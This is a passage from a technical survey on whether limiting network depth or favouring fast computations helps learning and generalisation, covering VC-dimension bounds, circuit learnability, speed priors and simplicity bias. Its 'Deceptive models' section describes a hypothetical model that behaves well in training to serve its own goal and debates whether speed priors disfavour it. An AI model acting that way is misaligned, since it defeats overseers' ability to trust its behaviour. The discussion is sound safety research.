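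A very tight depth limit can reduce the amount of data needed, because it also limits size. A circuit with five levels of two-input gates can have at most 31 gates feeding a single output, and for 31 gates the formula gives about 3,900 examples. That number is enough for any circuit of 31 gates, including a chain 31 levels deep, so the saving comes from having fewer gates.

The argument also applies to neural networks, because computers store weights with finite precision. If each weight has *b* bits, a network with *W* weights can compute at most 2<sup>*bW*</sup> functions, and the number of examples needed to learn grows in proportion to *bW*, regardless of the number of layers.

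### What the factor *L* in the VC-dimension means

Mathematicians usually let weights be arbitrary real numbers. The list of candidates is then infinite, so they replace ln *N* with the VC-dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If a class can produce any labelling of 1,000 inputs, the labels of 999 of them don't rule out any label for the last. For a class with VC-dimension *V*, the number of examples needed in the worst case is proportional to (*V* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

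Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, work out how this depends on depth. For ReLU networks with *W* weights and *L* layers, the largest possible VC-dimension lies between

*c* · *W L* log(*W*/*L*) and *C* · *W L* log *W*,

where *c* and *C* are constants. So if two families of networks have the same number of weights and one has half the layers, its worst-case need for data is roughly half as large. This is a real effect of depth at a fixed number of weights, and it favours the benefit claim.

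The proof of the lower bound shows where the factor *L* comes from. For 200,000 inputs split into 10,000 groups of 20, the construction stores each group's 20 labels as the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight for the right group, later layers extract its digits one at a time, and the network outputs the digit for the given input. A network with 103 layers and 10,642 weights can therefore label all 200,000 inputs in any way.

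The extra layers store almost no information. They read digits already in the weights, and 10,000 weights of 20 binary digits each hold 200,000 bits. If each weight had only 4 bits, the counting argument would limit the number of inputs to about 42,600, regardless of depth. If the construction reads four digits at a time, it needs only 28 layers, with 11,332 weights.

For units that can output only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the VC-dimension is proportional to *W* log *W*, without the factor *L*. Such units can't pass the unread digits on to the next layer.

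So the factor shows that depth can increase the amount of data needed if a learner is free to choose weights of this contrived kind. It doesn't show that training produces such weights, or that a given deep network needs more data than a shallow one on a given task. Neyshabur points out that the networks people use often have many more weights than training examples and can fit random labels perfectly, so bounds of size *W* or *WL* can't explain why they generalise.

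### Applying one rule many times

Learning theory has a cleaner way to add serial steps than adding layers. The learner has to find a single rule that reads a string of bits and appends one more. The rule is applied repeatedly, and the last bit after *T* rounds is the answer. More rounds add serial steps without changing the rule.

If the same rule is repeated for *T* steps and comes from a finite list of *N* rules, the number of examples that suffice for learning does not depend on *T*. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a bound proportional to ln *N* for any *T*, even if the learner sees only the final answers. This is because each rule yields exactly one *T*-step function, so there are never more than *N* functions to choose from. If each step has its own rule, however, the number of examples grows linearly with *T*, and in general no learner can avoid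 this.

For infinite classes, the answer depends on the class. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove that when a class has finite VC-dimension and the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples needed can grow with *T* at practically any rate from constant to linear. So using a tenth as many serial steps cuts the worst-case number of examples tenfold for some classes and not at all for others. They also prove that no VC-style measure can separate the classes with slower-than-linear growth from the rest.

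If the training data include the intermediate bits, the number of examples needed no longer depends on *T*. The data then show the rule's output at every step, so the same number of examples is enough for ten steps or ten million. In this setting, additional serial steps therefore require more data because the learner has to infer a long computation from its result alone.

### When the shallower network needs more data

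A depth limit can also increase the amount of data a network needs. Some functions can be computed by a small deep circuit but only by enormous shallow ones, so a learner restricted to shallow circuits would have to choose among far more candidates. This alone is weak evidence that the learner needs more data, because the counting bound gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than the learner needs.

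Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove that the cost can be real. They compare ReLU networks with two and three layers, both of unlimited width. Each learner looks for a network that fits the data and has small weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. (Engineers often add a penalty of this kind, called weight decay, to ordinary training.)

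The function to be learned takes two points on a sphere in *d* dimensions, computes their inner product, and applies a sawtooth function whose number of teeth grows with *d*. A three-layer network can compute the inner product in one hidden layer and the sawtooth in the other.

- With three layers, a number of examples on the order of *d*<sup>15</sup>/ε² brings the mean squared error below any chosen ε.
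- With two layers, the expected error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of examples grows exponentially with *d*, even if an oracle picks the best balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights small.

They also prove that if the two-layer learner needs only polynomially many examples for some function, so does the three-layer learner. Using two layers instead of three therefore cannot reduce the number of examples exponentially in this setting.

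A shallower network could still need far less data. The number of examples proven to be enough for three layers grows with roughly the sixth power of the number that two layers need. If two layers need 1,000 examples, the theorem guarantees only that about 10<sup>18</sup> are enough for three. Parkinson and colleagues say that their bounds are loose and expect the true figures to be smaller, but the result doesn't show whether a shallower network would need half as much data or a thousandth as much on an ordinary task.

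The theorem's target also becomes steeper without limit as *d* grows, which may not be typical of real data. And the theorem assumes that each learner finds the best network of its kind, so it leaves out the training process. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) does analyse gradient descent, on hierarchical functions, and again finds that deep networks need far fewer examples than shallow ones. In that analysis, training breaks a high-dimensional problem into a sequence of lower-dimensional ones.

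### Shallow AND/OR circuits are faster to learn

The counting argument leaves out computing time. A learner that checked all 2<sup>24,200</sup> circuits against its 168,000 examples would never finish, so a limit that led to a quicker method would be valuable even if it didn't reduce the amount of data needed.

*Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993) gives such a method for AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The method works because low-degree polynomials can closely approximate these circuits.

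To see how, write "true" as −1 and "false" as +1. The parity of a set of bits is then just their product, and every function of *n* bits is a weighted sum of parities. For example,

*a* AND *b* = ½ + ½*a* + ½*b* − ½*ab*.

The sum is −1 if both bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. The weight on each parity equals the fraction of inputs on which it agrees with the function minus the fraction on which it disagrees. The squares of all the weights add up to 1, so we can measure what share of that total belongs to parities of many bits. The share is 100% for the parity of 100 bits and almost zero for the AND of 100 bits, because the AND is nearly always false and the constant term alone predicts it well.

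Linial and colleagues prove that every AC0 circuit resembles the AND in this respect. For a circuit with *M* gates and depth *d*, the squared weights on parities of more than *t* bits add up to at most

2*M* · 2<sup>−*t*<sup>1/*d*</sup>/20</sup>.

The proof fixes most of the inputs at random. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a "false" and becomes constant, and an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a "true" and does the same. By Håstad's switching lemma, what is left of the two lowest levels can very probably be rewritten with the ANDs and ORs exchanged. One of these levels then merges with the level above, which makes the circuit one level shallower. After enough rounds of this, the circuit very probably reduces to a polynomial of low degree in the remaining inputs. A parity of many bits doesn't simplify like this, because fixing any number of its inputs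 leaves the parity of the others (or its opposite). A shallow circuit therefore can't agree with it much more often than chance.

The learning algorithm follows directly:

1. Collect random inputs with their labels.
2. For each set of at most *k* inputs, multiply each label by the parity of that set and average over the examples. This estimates the weight on that parity.
3. To predict a new label, add up the estimated terms and take the sign.

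A *k* of about (20 log₂(2*M*/ε))<sup>*d*</sup> is enough. There are roughly *n*<sup>*k*</sup> sets to estimate, so the running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Its exponent grows as a power of log *n*.

Depth matters a great deal in this theorem because *d* is the exponent in the formula for *k*. Adding one level to a circuit without adding any gates multiplies the bound on *k* by 20 log₂(2*M*/ε). But the benefit of a smaller depth is in computing time. The algorithm is also allowed about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> examples, far more than the counting bound requires, so it uses extra data to avoid searching through every circuit.

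The constants make the guarantee useless for circuits of modest size. With 1,000 gates, a depth of 2 and an error of 10%, *k* is about 82,000. If the circuit has 100 inputs, a parity can involve at most 100 bits, so the algorithm would have to estimate all 2<sup>100</sup> parities.

The theorem also assumes that every input is equally likely, which is not true of text or images. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption in *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models*, giving a quasi-polynomial algorithm for certain kinds of correlated inputs, including the Ising model from physics, in which neighbouring bits tend to agree or disagree. Some assumption about the inputs seems necessary. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) notes that without one, the best known method for learning depth-two circuits of polynomial size takes time 2<sup>O(*n*<sup>1/3</sup>)</sup>.

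The result is also weaker for circuits with stronger gates. If the circuits can also count modulo a prime number, a quasi-polynomial algorithm can learn them, but it needs labels for inputs it selects. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), researchers don't know whether even a subexponential algorithm could learn these circuits from random examples.

### Shallow circuits that are infeasible to learn

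A single unit in a neural network can take a majority vote, so constant-depth networks belong with TC0 rather than AC0. The favourable results on computing time do not extend to TC0 if a standard problem in cryptography is hard. Under that assumption, Naor and Reingold (2004), in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, construct functions in TC0 that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones.

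Their function has a secret key of *n* + 1 numbers, *a*₀ to *a*<sub>*n*</sub>. Each input bit that equals 1 brings its number into a product, and this product becomes an exponent:

*f*(*x*) = *g* raised to the power *a*₀ × (the product of all *a*<sub>*i*</sub> with *x*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1), modulo a large prime *P*.

A small example shows how the function scrambles its input. Let *P* = 23, *g* = 2, and the key be 3, 5, 7, 2. For the input 101, the exponent is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. Dividing 2<sup>30</sup> by 23 leaves a remainder of 3, which is the output. The input 111 gives 2, and 110 gives 18. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to predict the next value from the earlier ones.

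A constant-depth threshold circuit can do this computation, even though multiplying many numbers and then raising *g* to a huge power looks serial. Such circuits can multiply a whole list of numbers. Raising *g* to the power also becomes a product if the circuit stores *g*<sup>*a*₀</sup> raised to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the binary digits of the exponent then determine which stored numbers to multiply. The circuit therefore needs to compute only two products, one after the other.

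This construction's security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is roughly that someone who sees *g*, *g*<sup>*a*</sup> and *g*<sup>*b*</sup> cannot efficiently tell *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> from *g* raised to a random power. Naor and Reingold give a second construction that is secure if factoring certain large numbers is hard. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) instead bases pseudorandomness in TC0 on the worst-case difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

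Valiant had already seen that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions, even if it can ask for their values on inputs it chooses. Nobody can predict the unseen values of a truly random function. An efficient algorithm that predicted the unseen values of *f* better than by guessing would therefore reveal that *f* was not random, which would contradict the assumption.

The obstacle is computation rather than a lack of data. Suppose there are 100 input bits, *P* and *g* are public, and each of the 101 secret numbers has 256 bits. The key then has 25,856 bits, and by the counting formula about 179,000 examples are enough for 10% error. Those examples rule out the keys with higher error, but finding any of the remaining keys would take an infeasible amount of computing.

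Learning can still be computationally hard when networks are restricted to even fewer layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a class of depth-two threshold networks that no efficient algorithm can learn if certain lattice problems are hard, even if the algorithm can use any kind of model to make its predictions. Neyshabur reports a similar result for networks with one hidden layer whose number of units grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

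Great depth does not by itself make learning infeasible, either. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) cites a proof that a single neuron, applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any feedforward circuit built from neurons of the same kind, and that a learner can find this neuron efficiently if the training data include the intermediate steps.

All the hardness results concern worst cases. Real tasks are not designed to hide a secret key, and training often succeeds on them. But assuming the cryptography is sound, the results do rule out the claim that a constant depth limit is enough on its own to make learning feasible.

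### Gradient training may need a shallow foothold

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is much more limited than efficient algorithms in general. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) argues that gradient descent can learn a deep function only if a shallow network can approximate it to some extent.

The paper's main example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for *n* rounds. The network must classify points by whether they lie in the remaining set. A network of width 10 with 2*n* + 1 layers can do this exactly because the pieces are copies of one another, so it can repeatedly fold them on top of each other and process them together. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

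How hard the task is to learn depends on where the negative examples come from. In what Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call a coarse distribution, they come equally from all rounds. Many then lie in the large gaps removed early, and a shallow network can classify those correctly. In the finest distribution, all negative examples come from the gaps removed in the last round, and a shallow network does little better than guessing.

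They prove that training on the finest distribution fails from the start, even in a network deep enough to compute the answer. A ReLU network's output is made of straight segments, and with random initial weights the bends between them almost certainly miss the tiny pieces of the Cantor set, so the output is a straight line within each piece. The negative examples lie in the middle of the piece and the positive ones lie symmetrically on both sides, so their average positions coincide and their effects on each weight cancel. The gradient, which the algorithm uses to adjust the weights, is therefore exactly zero, and the error stays at one half.

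For a network with 10 layers of 100 units and a 95% chance of failure, the proof requires about 40 rounds, which leaves pieces roughly 10<sup>−19</sup> long. Ordinary 64-bit numbers near 1 are about 10<sup>−16</sup> apart, so most computers could not represent the task.

They found the same pattern in experiments on a much less extreme task, training networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds. On a coarse distribution, a wide enough five-layer network reached almost zero error, and deeper networks beat shallower ones with a similar number of weights. As the distribution became finer, the accuracy of the best five-layer network fell sharply. But on another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, wide networks did equally well on coarse and fine distributions.

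They conjectured that, in general, gradient training of a deep network will fail if shallow networks can do no better than guess. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove part of this in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. If no three-layer network of a certain width can do even slightly better than guessing on a function, gradient descent on a deeper network can't learn that function in a polynomial number of steps. Gradient descent therefore cannot learn Telgarsky's sawtooth, although a deep network can compute it.

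The proof has several limitations. It allows the three-layer network a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU. It assumes that every training step uses the exact average over all possible inputs, whereas real training uses small random batches. That difference could matter, because a suitable network trained on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm.

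Parity shows that such failures may have little to do with depth. Suppose the label is the parity of some unknown subset of 100 bits. There are 2<sup>100</sup> subsets, so by the counting formula about 720 examples are enough, and solving a set of linear equations finds the subset quickly. A two-layer ReLU network can compute the answer. Yet Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can learn parities using only approximate averages over the data, which is roughly how gradient descent with large batches works.

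If the conjecture is right, gradient training cannot learn functions that have no useful shallow approximation, however many layers the network has, so a depth limit is less of a safeguard than it seems. The limit would mostly remove the accurate versions of functions that a shallow network gets partly right. On the coarse Cantor set, those functions gave deeper networks their lower error. The function of distance from the origin that Eldan and Shamir studied may be another case, since two-layer networks seem able to approximate it roughly. Whether training a deeper network would learn it to full accuracy is an open question.

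## Would a learner that prefers fast programs generalise well?

A learner can favour fast computations without ruling out slow ones. Theorists study this with learners whose candidate rules are computer programs. Such a learner gives every program a weight before seeing any data, discards the programs that disagree with the data, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. Statisticians call the starting weights a prior, and a speed prior gives more weight to programs that run fast. Several priors share that name, and they can favour opposite rules.

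### Length plus the logarithm of time

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prior gives a program *p* of |*p*| bits the weight 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, however slowly the program runs. This weight is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Nobody can compute the prior exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print anything.

Leonid Levin's measure adds a charge for time. The cost of a string *x* is

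Kt(*x*) = the smallest value of |*p*| + log₂ *t*, over all programs *p* that print *x*,

where *t* is the number of steps the program takes. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) turns a penalty of this kind into a prior that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. In *The New AI*, he reasons that if a machine with limited resources generates the data, the total prior probability of everything that takes more than *t* steps to compute should be at most proportional to 1/*t*.

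The definition uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, every program of up to *i* bits gets 2<sup>*i*−|*p*|</sup> steps, and later phases count for less. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that this gives a program a weight of about 2<sup>−2|*p*|</sup>/*t*, so its length counts twice. The paper proposes a variant with the weight 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>/*t*, which matches Levin's measure.

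### A loop against a stored table

Suppose two programs give the right answer on every training example. One is 100 bits long and uses a loop to compute each answer in 1,000 steps. The other is 50,000 bits long, nearly all of them stored answers, and looks up each answer in 20 steps. Only the program with the loop can answer questions that were not in the training data.

| Cost | Loop | Stored table | Cheaper |
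|---|---|---|---|
| Length + log₂ time (Levin) | 110 | 50,004 | Loop |
| 2 × length + log₂ time (Schmidhuber) | 210 | 100,004 | Loop |
| Length + 1 bit per step | 1,100 | 50,020 | Loop |
| Length + 100 bits per step | 100,100 | 52,000 | Stored table |
| Time alone | 1,000 | 20 | Stored table |

Under Levin's measure, running 50 times faster makes up for less than 6 bits of extra program length. The loop would have to take about 2<sup>49,904</sup> steps before the learner preferred the other program. If each step instead adds a fixed *c* bits to a program's score, the two programs tie when 100 + 1,000*c* = 50,000 + 20*c*, so the learner memorises when *c* is above about 51.

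The break-even penalty also depends on the data. If twice as many examples double the size of the table but leave the loop unchanged, the break-even penalty rises to about 102 bits per step. More varied training data therefore make memorising less favourable at any fixed penalty.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collects arguments for and against speed priors. One objection is that somebody has to choose how heavily to penalise computation time, and that a strong enough penalty leaves only a lookup table. The calculation supports this for a fixed penalty per step, but not for the logarithmic penalty in Levin's and Schmidhuber's versions.

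### How many errors does the charge for time add?

A logarithmic penalty on running time reduces accuracy only slightly. Filan and colleagues prove that if a deterministic program generates the sequence, their variant makes at most twice the natural logarithm of 1/*w* wrong predictions, where *w* is the program's weight. For example, a 100-bit program that needs *n*² steps to print its first *n* bits has a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>/10<sup>12</sup> after a million bits, so the learner makes at most 194 errors. The same calculation for Solomonoff's prior gives a bound of 139.

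Dividing each program's weight by its running time can only weaken this guarantee, but it makes the prior computable, although not practical. The fastest known method for computing Filan and colleagues' variant takes time doubly exponential in the length of the sequence. Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method can closely approximate either speed prior. If one existed, someone could use it to quickly compute a sequence in which every term was the opposite of the learner's prediction. The learner would then be wrong every time, which would contradict its guarantee.

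There is a little experimental evidence. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber reports that a closely related search procedure found neural network weights that generalised far better on several toy problems than those found by ordinary training. The search favoured programs that were both short and fast, so the result doesn't show which preference helped.

### Charging for gates or levels

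Running time on an ordinary serial computer counts every operation, including those that could run in parallel. Discussions of neural networks therefore often use circuits instead of programs, with a penalty on size (the number of gates) or depth (the number of levels). *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* treats priors on circuit size, circuit depth and running time as three different priors.

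Penalising circuit size also penalises description length, since every extra gate takes more bits to describe. Hubinger likes this version because nobody has to choose how heavily to penalise each step. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) cites a theorem by Allender and colleagues that relates circuit size to program length and running time. For each program that produces a given output, add its length to the time it takes to look up any one bit of that output, using the time itself rather than its logarithm. The smallest such sum is polynomially related to the size of the smallest circuit. But the polynomials go up to the fourth power, so we can't use the theorem to determine which of two particular rules has the smaller circuit.

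Circuits have no loops, so the 1,000-step loop has to be unrolled into 1,000 copies of the same few gates. Each gate takes roughly 25 bits to describe, so a circuit for an arbitrary table of 50,000 bits needs at least 2,000 gates. The unrolled loop needs more than 2,000 if each step takes more than two gates, so penalising circuit size doesn't guarantee that the learner will choose the loop over the table.

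A penalty on depth alone can favour the table much more strongly. If each input has 16 bits, a circuit of two-input gates can compare the input with all the stored entries at once in 4 levels and combine the results in another 16. The table needs about 20 levels in total, however many gates it uses. The loop needs at least 1,000 levels if each step depends on the previous one and no shortcut exists.

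### When a shallow rule beats the table

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* replied that penalising depth doesn't always lead to memorisation, because some rules need less depth than a general lookup table. The table needs a depth that grows with the logarithm of its size, but if the answer is the last bit of the input, a circuit can copy that bit.

For parity, a less trivial case, a table of a million 1,000-bit examples takes 10 levels to compare the input with every example and 20 to combine the results. Computing the parity of 1,000 bits takes only 10 levels, so even a learner that minimised only depth would prefer the true rule to this table.

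Hubinger answered that realistic tasks probably need more than logarithmic depth, and called this a mild assumption. It is a stronger assumption than that, because even composing a long list of permutations of five objects needs only logarithmic depth. But a comparison with a particular table depends on the actual number of levels, including constant factors, and a useful rule could easily take more than 30. A penalty on depth would then favour the table. A real network's limited number of weights prevents it from storing such a table once the training set is too large to fit in them.

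### Unrolled loops and colliding spheres

Hubinger's second example of bad generalisation is the unrolled loop. If no training example needs more than ten rounds of a loop, a program can contain ten copies of the loop's body and omit the instructions that decide whether to repeat it. This program runs slightly faster than one with the loop, but fails on problems that need more than ten rounds.

Levin's measure does not favour unrolling a loop. If the loop's body takes 40 bits, nine extra copies add 360 bits, and even halving the running time saves only one. But in a circuit every loop is already unrolled, so no penalty on size or depth can make the learner choose a real loop. The same is true of an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers.

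In the third example, perfect spheres bounce around in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with close neighbours. A learner that prefers short programs should find one rule for collisions between any two spheres, but a learner that prefers fast programs would check only neighbouring spheres for collisions, so its predictions would fail once the spheres mixed.

The strength of this example again depends on how we count time. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs to check, but if each sphere has six neighbours and we check only neighbouring pairs, there are 300.

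- **Logarithmic charge.** Checking about 16 times fewer pairs saves 4 bits. A list of the 300 pairs takes over 1,000 bits, so the general rule wins unless the neighbours follow a very simple pattern.
- **One bit per step.** Leaving out 4,650 checks saves at least 4,650 bits, which is more than a compact list costs, so the local rule wins.
- **Depth.** All the checks can run at the same time. Combining 99 results for each sphere takes 7 levels, and combining 6 takes 3, so the local rule saves only 4 levels.

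The shortcut mostly saves parallel work, so the example is a much better argument against penalising total computation than against penalising serial depth. Hubinger also answers both arguments by arguing that even the local rule would handle collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood, and that training data with enough mixing would force the learner to find the general rule.

### Double descent concerns width

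Hubinger's evidence from real networks is double descent, which OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes in several kinds of network, including transformers. As a network gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at the size where the network can only just fit the training set, and then falls again. Smaller networks do less computation, so Hubinger argues that choosing the fastest network that fits the data would put the learner at the peak.

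A commenter objected that these experiments vary the network's width. Extra width adds much parallel work but very few serial steps, so the peak is weak evidence about networks with fewer layers. A shallow network can also be wide enough to fit the training set easily, which would keep it away from the peak.

In a reply in the post, Hubinger makes the same distinction and adds that language models with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. This suggests that a moderate penalty on depth need not do harm, but not that it would help. In an earlier post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, Hubinger had read the same phenomenon as strong evidence that implicit preferences for simplicity and speed help modern machine learning to work. Because the phenomenon can be used to support both conclusions, it is weak evidence for either.

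### The brain and the physical world

The comparison with the brain is an argument for speed priors. The brain has a huge amount of accessible memory but runs slowly, so it can store information easily, but long serial computations take it a long time. People generalise well, and Hubinger argues that if these constraints shape what people learn, the brain has something like a speed prior.

Hubinger replies that nobody knows how much of this ability comes from the speed limit and how much from the brain's other features. There is no faster but otherwise identical brain to compare it with. People can also think about a hard problem for hours, reusing the same neurons, so slow neurons limit steps per second much more than steps per problem.

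A prior on short programs seems to suit fundamental physics better than a speed prior does. The basic equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page but are notoriously slow to simulate, and Hubinger sees no sign of the known shortcuts in nature. Speed priors may suit things that evolution or engineers have made energy-efficient, because saving energy often means doing less computation. A preference for speed helps if fast processes produced the data, so its value probably varies from one subject to another.

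### Learning with limited computing time

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concludes that, if computing time were unlimited, the best predictor would be a version of Solomonoff's prior in which programs can also use everything the learner already knows. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code contains extra information about the data. This result does not involve speed, so it gives no reason to think that preferring fast programs would improve an ideal learner.

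Real learners have to trade computing time against the amount of data they need, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave it to others to analyse that trade-off. They describe an approximation that runs all programs side by side and gives each program of *n* bits a share 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of the computing time. It can compete with any program that is both short and fast, but the slowdown is exponential in the program's length and would be a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup> for the 100-bit loop.

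They suggest using the ideal predictor as a baseline for measuring how real systems fall short, including through limits on computation. For neural networks, they cite work suggesting that random weights favour functions that narrow networks can compute, and that a certain measure of weight size tracks the size of the smallest circuit, but neither finding is about depth.

### Deceptive models

Much of the interest in speed priors comes from AI safety. A deceptive model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so serves that goal. It must do this reasoning in addition to its task, so a preference for speed might disfavour it. Carlsmith discusses the extra reasoning as an argument against expecting such models. Hubinger raises three objections. First, the prior must also penalise length, to avoid lookup tables, and the honest model might be so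 much longer that its speed doesn't make up for it. Second, a deceptive model with memory could store its conclusion and look it up, which takes almost no computation. Third, a model might solve its task by searching for an algorithm, and the fastest search would tend to find simple algorithms that are easy to reach, whether or not they run fast. This objection builds on Hubinger's earlier *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* Hubinger still thinks that moving towards a preference for speed would probably make models safer, at some risk to their performance, while *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more optimistic. A penalty on depth would count the extra reasoning only if it lengthened the chain of steps, and some of it could run in parallel with the task.

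### Penalties and limits

A penalty on running time counts slightly against a program for every extra step, whereas a limit only rules out programs that exceed it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* defines a measure with a limit, the length of the shortest program that finishes within a fixed time. In the earlier comparison, the loop is 100 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, while the stored table is 50,000 bits long. Both programs are allowed under a limit of 1,000 steps, and the loop is shorter, but lowering the limit to 999 steps rules out the loop and leaves only the table.

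Filan and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a method Vovk published in 1989, which fixes a polynomial time limit in advance. Vovk's method runs in polynomial time, unlike either speed prior, but it is guaranteed to predict only processes that stay within the chosen limit. Filan and colleagues' prior covers every process whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, so nobody has to guess the right limit.

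The number of layers in a network is a limit of this kind. Gemma 3 1B can take up to 4,490 serial steps in one pass, by the hand count, but this limit gives a rule that needs 50 steps no advantage over one that needs 4,000. The arguments for and against speed priors apply to such a network only if training adds a preference for fewer steps, perhaps through the "low-hanging fruit prior", a proposed tendency to learn first whatever is easiest to reach.

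## Do networks lean towards shallow computations when they have layers to spare?

A ten-layer network can usually compute anything that a five-layer network of the same width can, because the extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. According to the preference claim, training tends to find rules that need only a few of the layers. The architecture could cause this tendency by making some functions much more likely than others before training starts, or the training procedure could add a further bias. Researchers study the architecture alone by looking at networks with random weights.

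### Random weights favour functions with short descriptions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, work with functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so each function amounts to a list of 128 answers, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with 10 layers of 40 units and recorded which function it computed each time. This gives an estimate of

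*P*(*f*) = the probability that a network with random weights computes *f*.

If all functions were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions turn up very often, and they tend to be simple. The probabilities obey a bound of the form

*P*(*f*) ≲ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>,

where *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of the list of answers, and *a* and *b* are constants that don't depend on *f*. Nobody can compute the true shortest description, so Mingard and colleagues use a measure based on file compression. Like Solomonoff's prior, the resulting bias ignores how many steps a function takes.

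The bias has to be steep to be useful, because the number of functions with description length *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. If the probability of each function falls as 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute a function of length 20 as one of length 100. If it falls only as 2<sup>−0.8*K*</sup>, functions of length 100 are together about 65,000 times as likely as functions of length 20.

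To test whether the bias matters for generalisation, Mingard and colleagues needed a network in which they could weaken it. They replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, because the bias of a tanh network weakens as the spread of its random weights increases. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. There are 2<sup>64</sup> functions that fit the training half, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the other half.

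With a spread of 1, training usually found a function simpler than the true one. With a spread of 8, it usually found a more complex one and made many more errors when the true function was simple. Even at that setting, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex ones. When the true function was complex, both networks did badly.

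Mingard and colleagues found that tanh networks had higher error on new images when they had more layers or a wider spread of weights. They trained networks of three depths on 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. All of the networks fitted their training images perfectly. Adding layers and widening the spread of the weights both push a network towards what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from one layer to the next.

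On its own, this experiment favours the benefit claim, because the networks with fewer layers had a stronger simplicity bias and made fewer errors. But adding layers also added weights, and the effect may be specific to tanh. When Mingard and colleagues used ReLU for the seven-bit functions, the bias barely changed with the spread of the weights.

### Why ReLU networks stay simple as they get deeper

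Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compare many architectures in the same way in *Neural Redshift*. They give each network random weights, evaluate it on a grid of points and compute three measures of the resulting function's complexity. The first is the average frequency of the waves that add up to the function, which is low for a smooth function and high for a rapidly wiggling one. The other two use polynomials and file compression. All three usually rank random networks in much the same order.

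| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| More units in each layer | None |
| More layers, with ReLU | Almost none |
| More layers, with tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Large increase |
| Shortcut connections past each layer | Very low complexity at any depth |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Units that multiply two signals | Increase with depth, even with ReLU |

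ReLU and tanh respond differently to large weights. If we double the weights and bias of a ReLU unit, its output doubles but still bends in the same place, so a layer with larger weights gives a taller function of the same shape. A tanh unit can't go above 1 or below −1, so larger weights squeeze its rise into a narrower range of inputs until it is nearly a step. The next tanh layer sharpens the step further, and two inputs that start close together can end up far apart. This explains why weight size hardly matters for ReLU networks, but the evidence that depth hardly matters for them is experimental.

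The two sets of results are compatible because extra layers weaken the simplicity bias of tanh networks with large weights, but not that of ReLU networks. Transformers combine parts that raise complexity (attention multiplies signals) with parts that lower it (normalisation and shortcut connections). Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens with untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that the sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's usual activation function, a smooth variant of ReLU, with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, and adding blocks increased the differences between activation functions.

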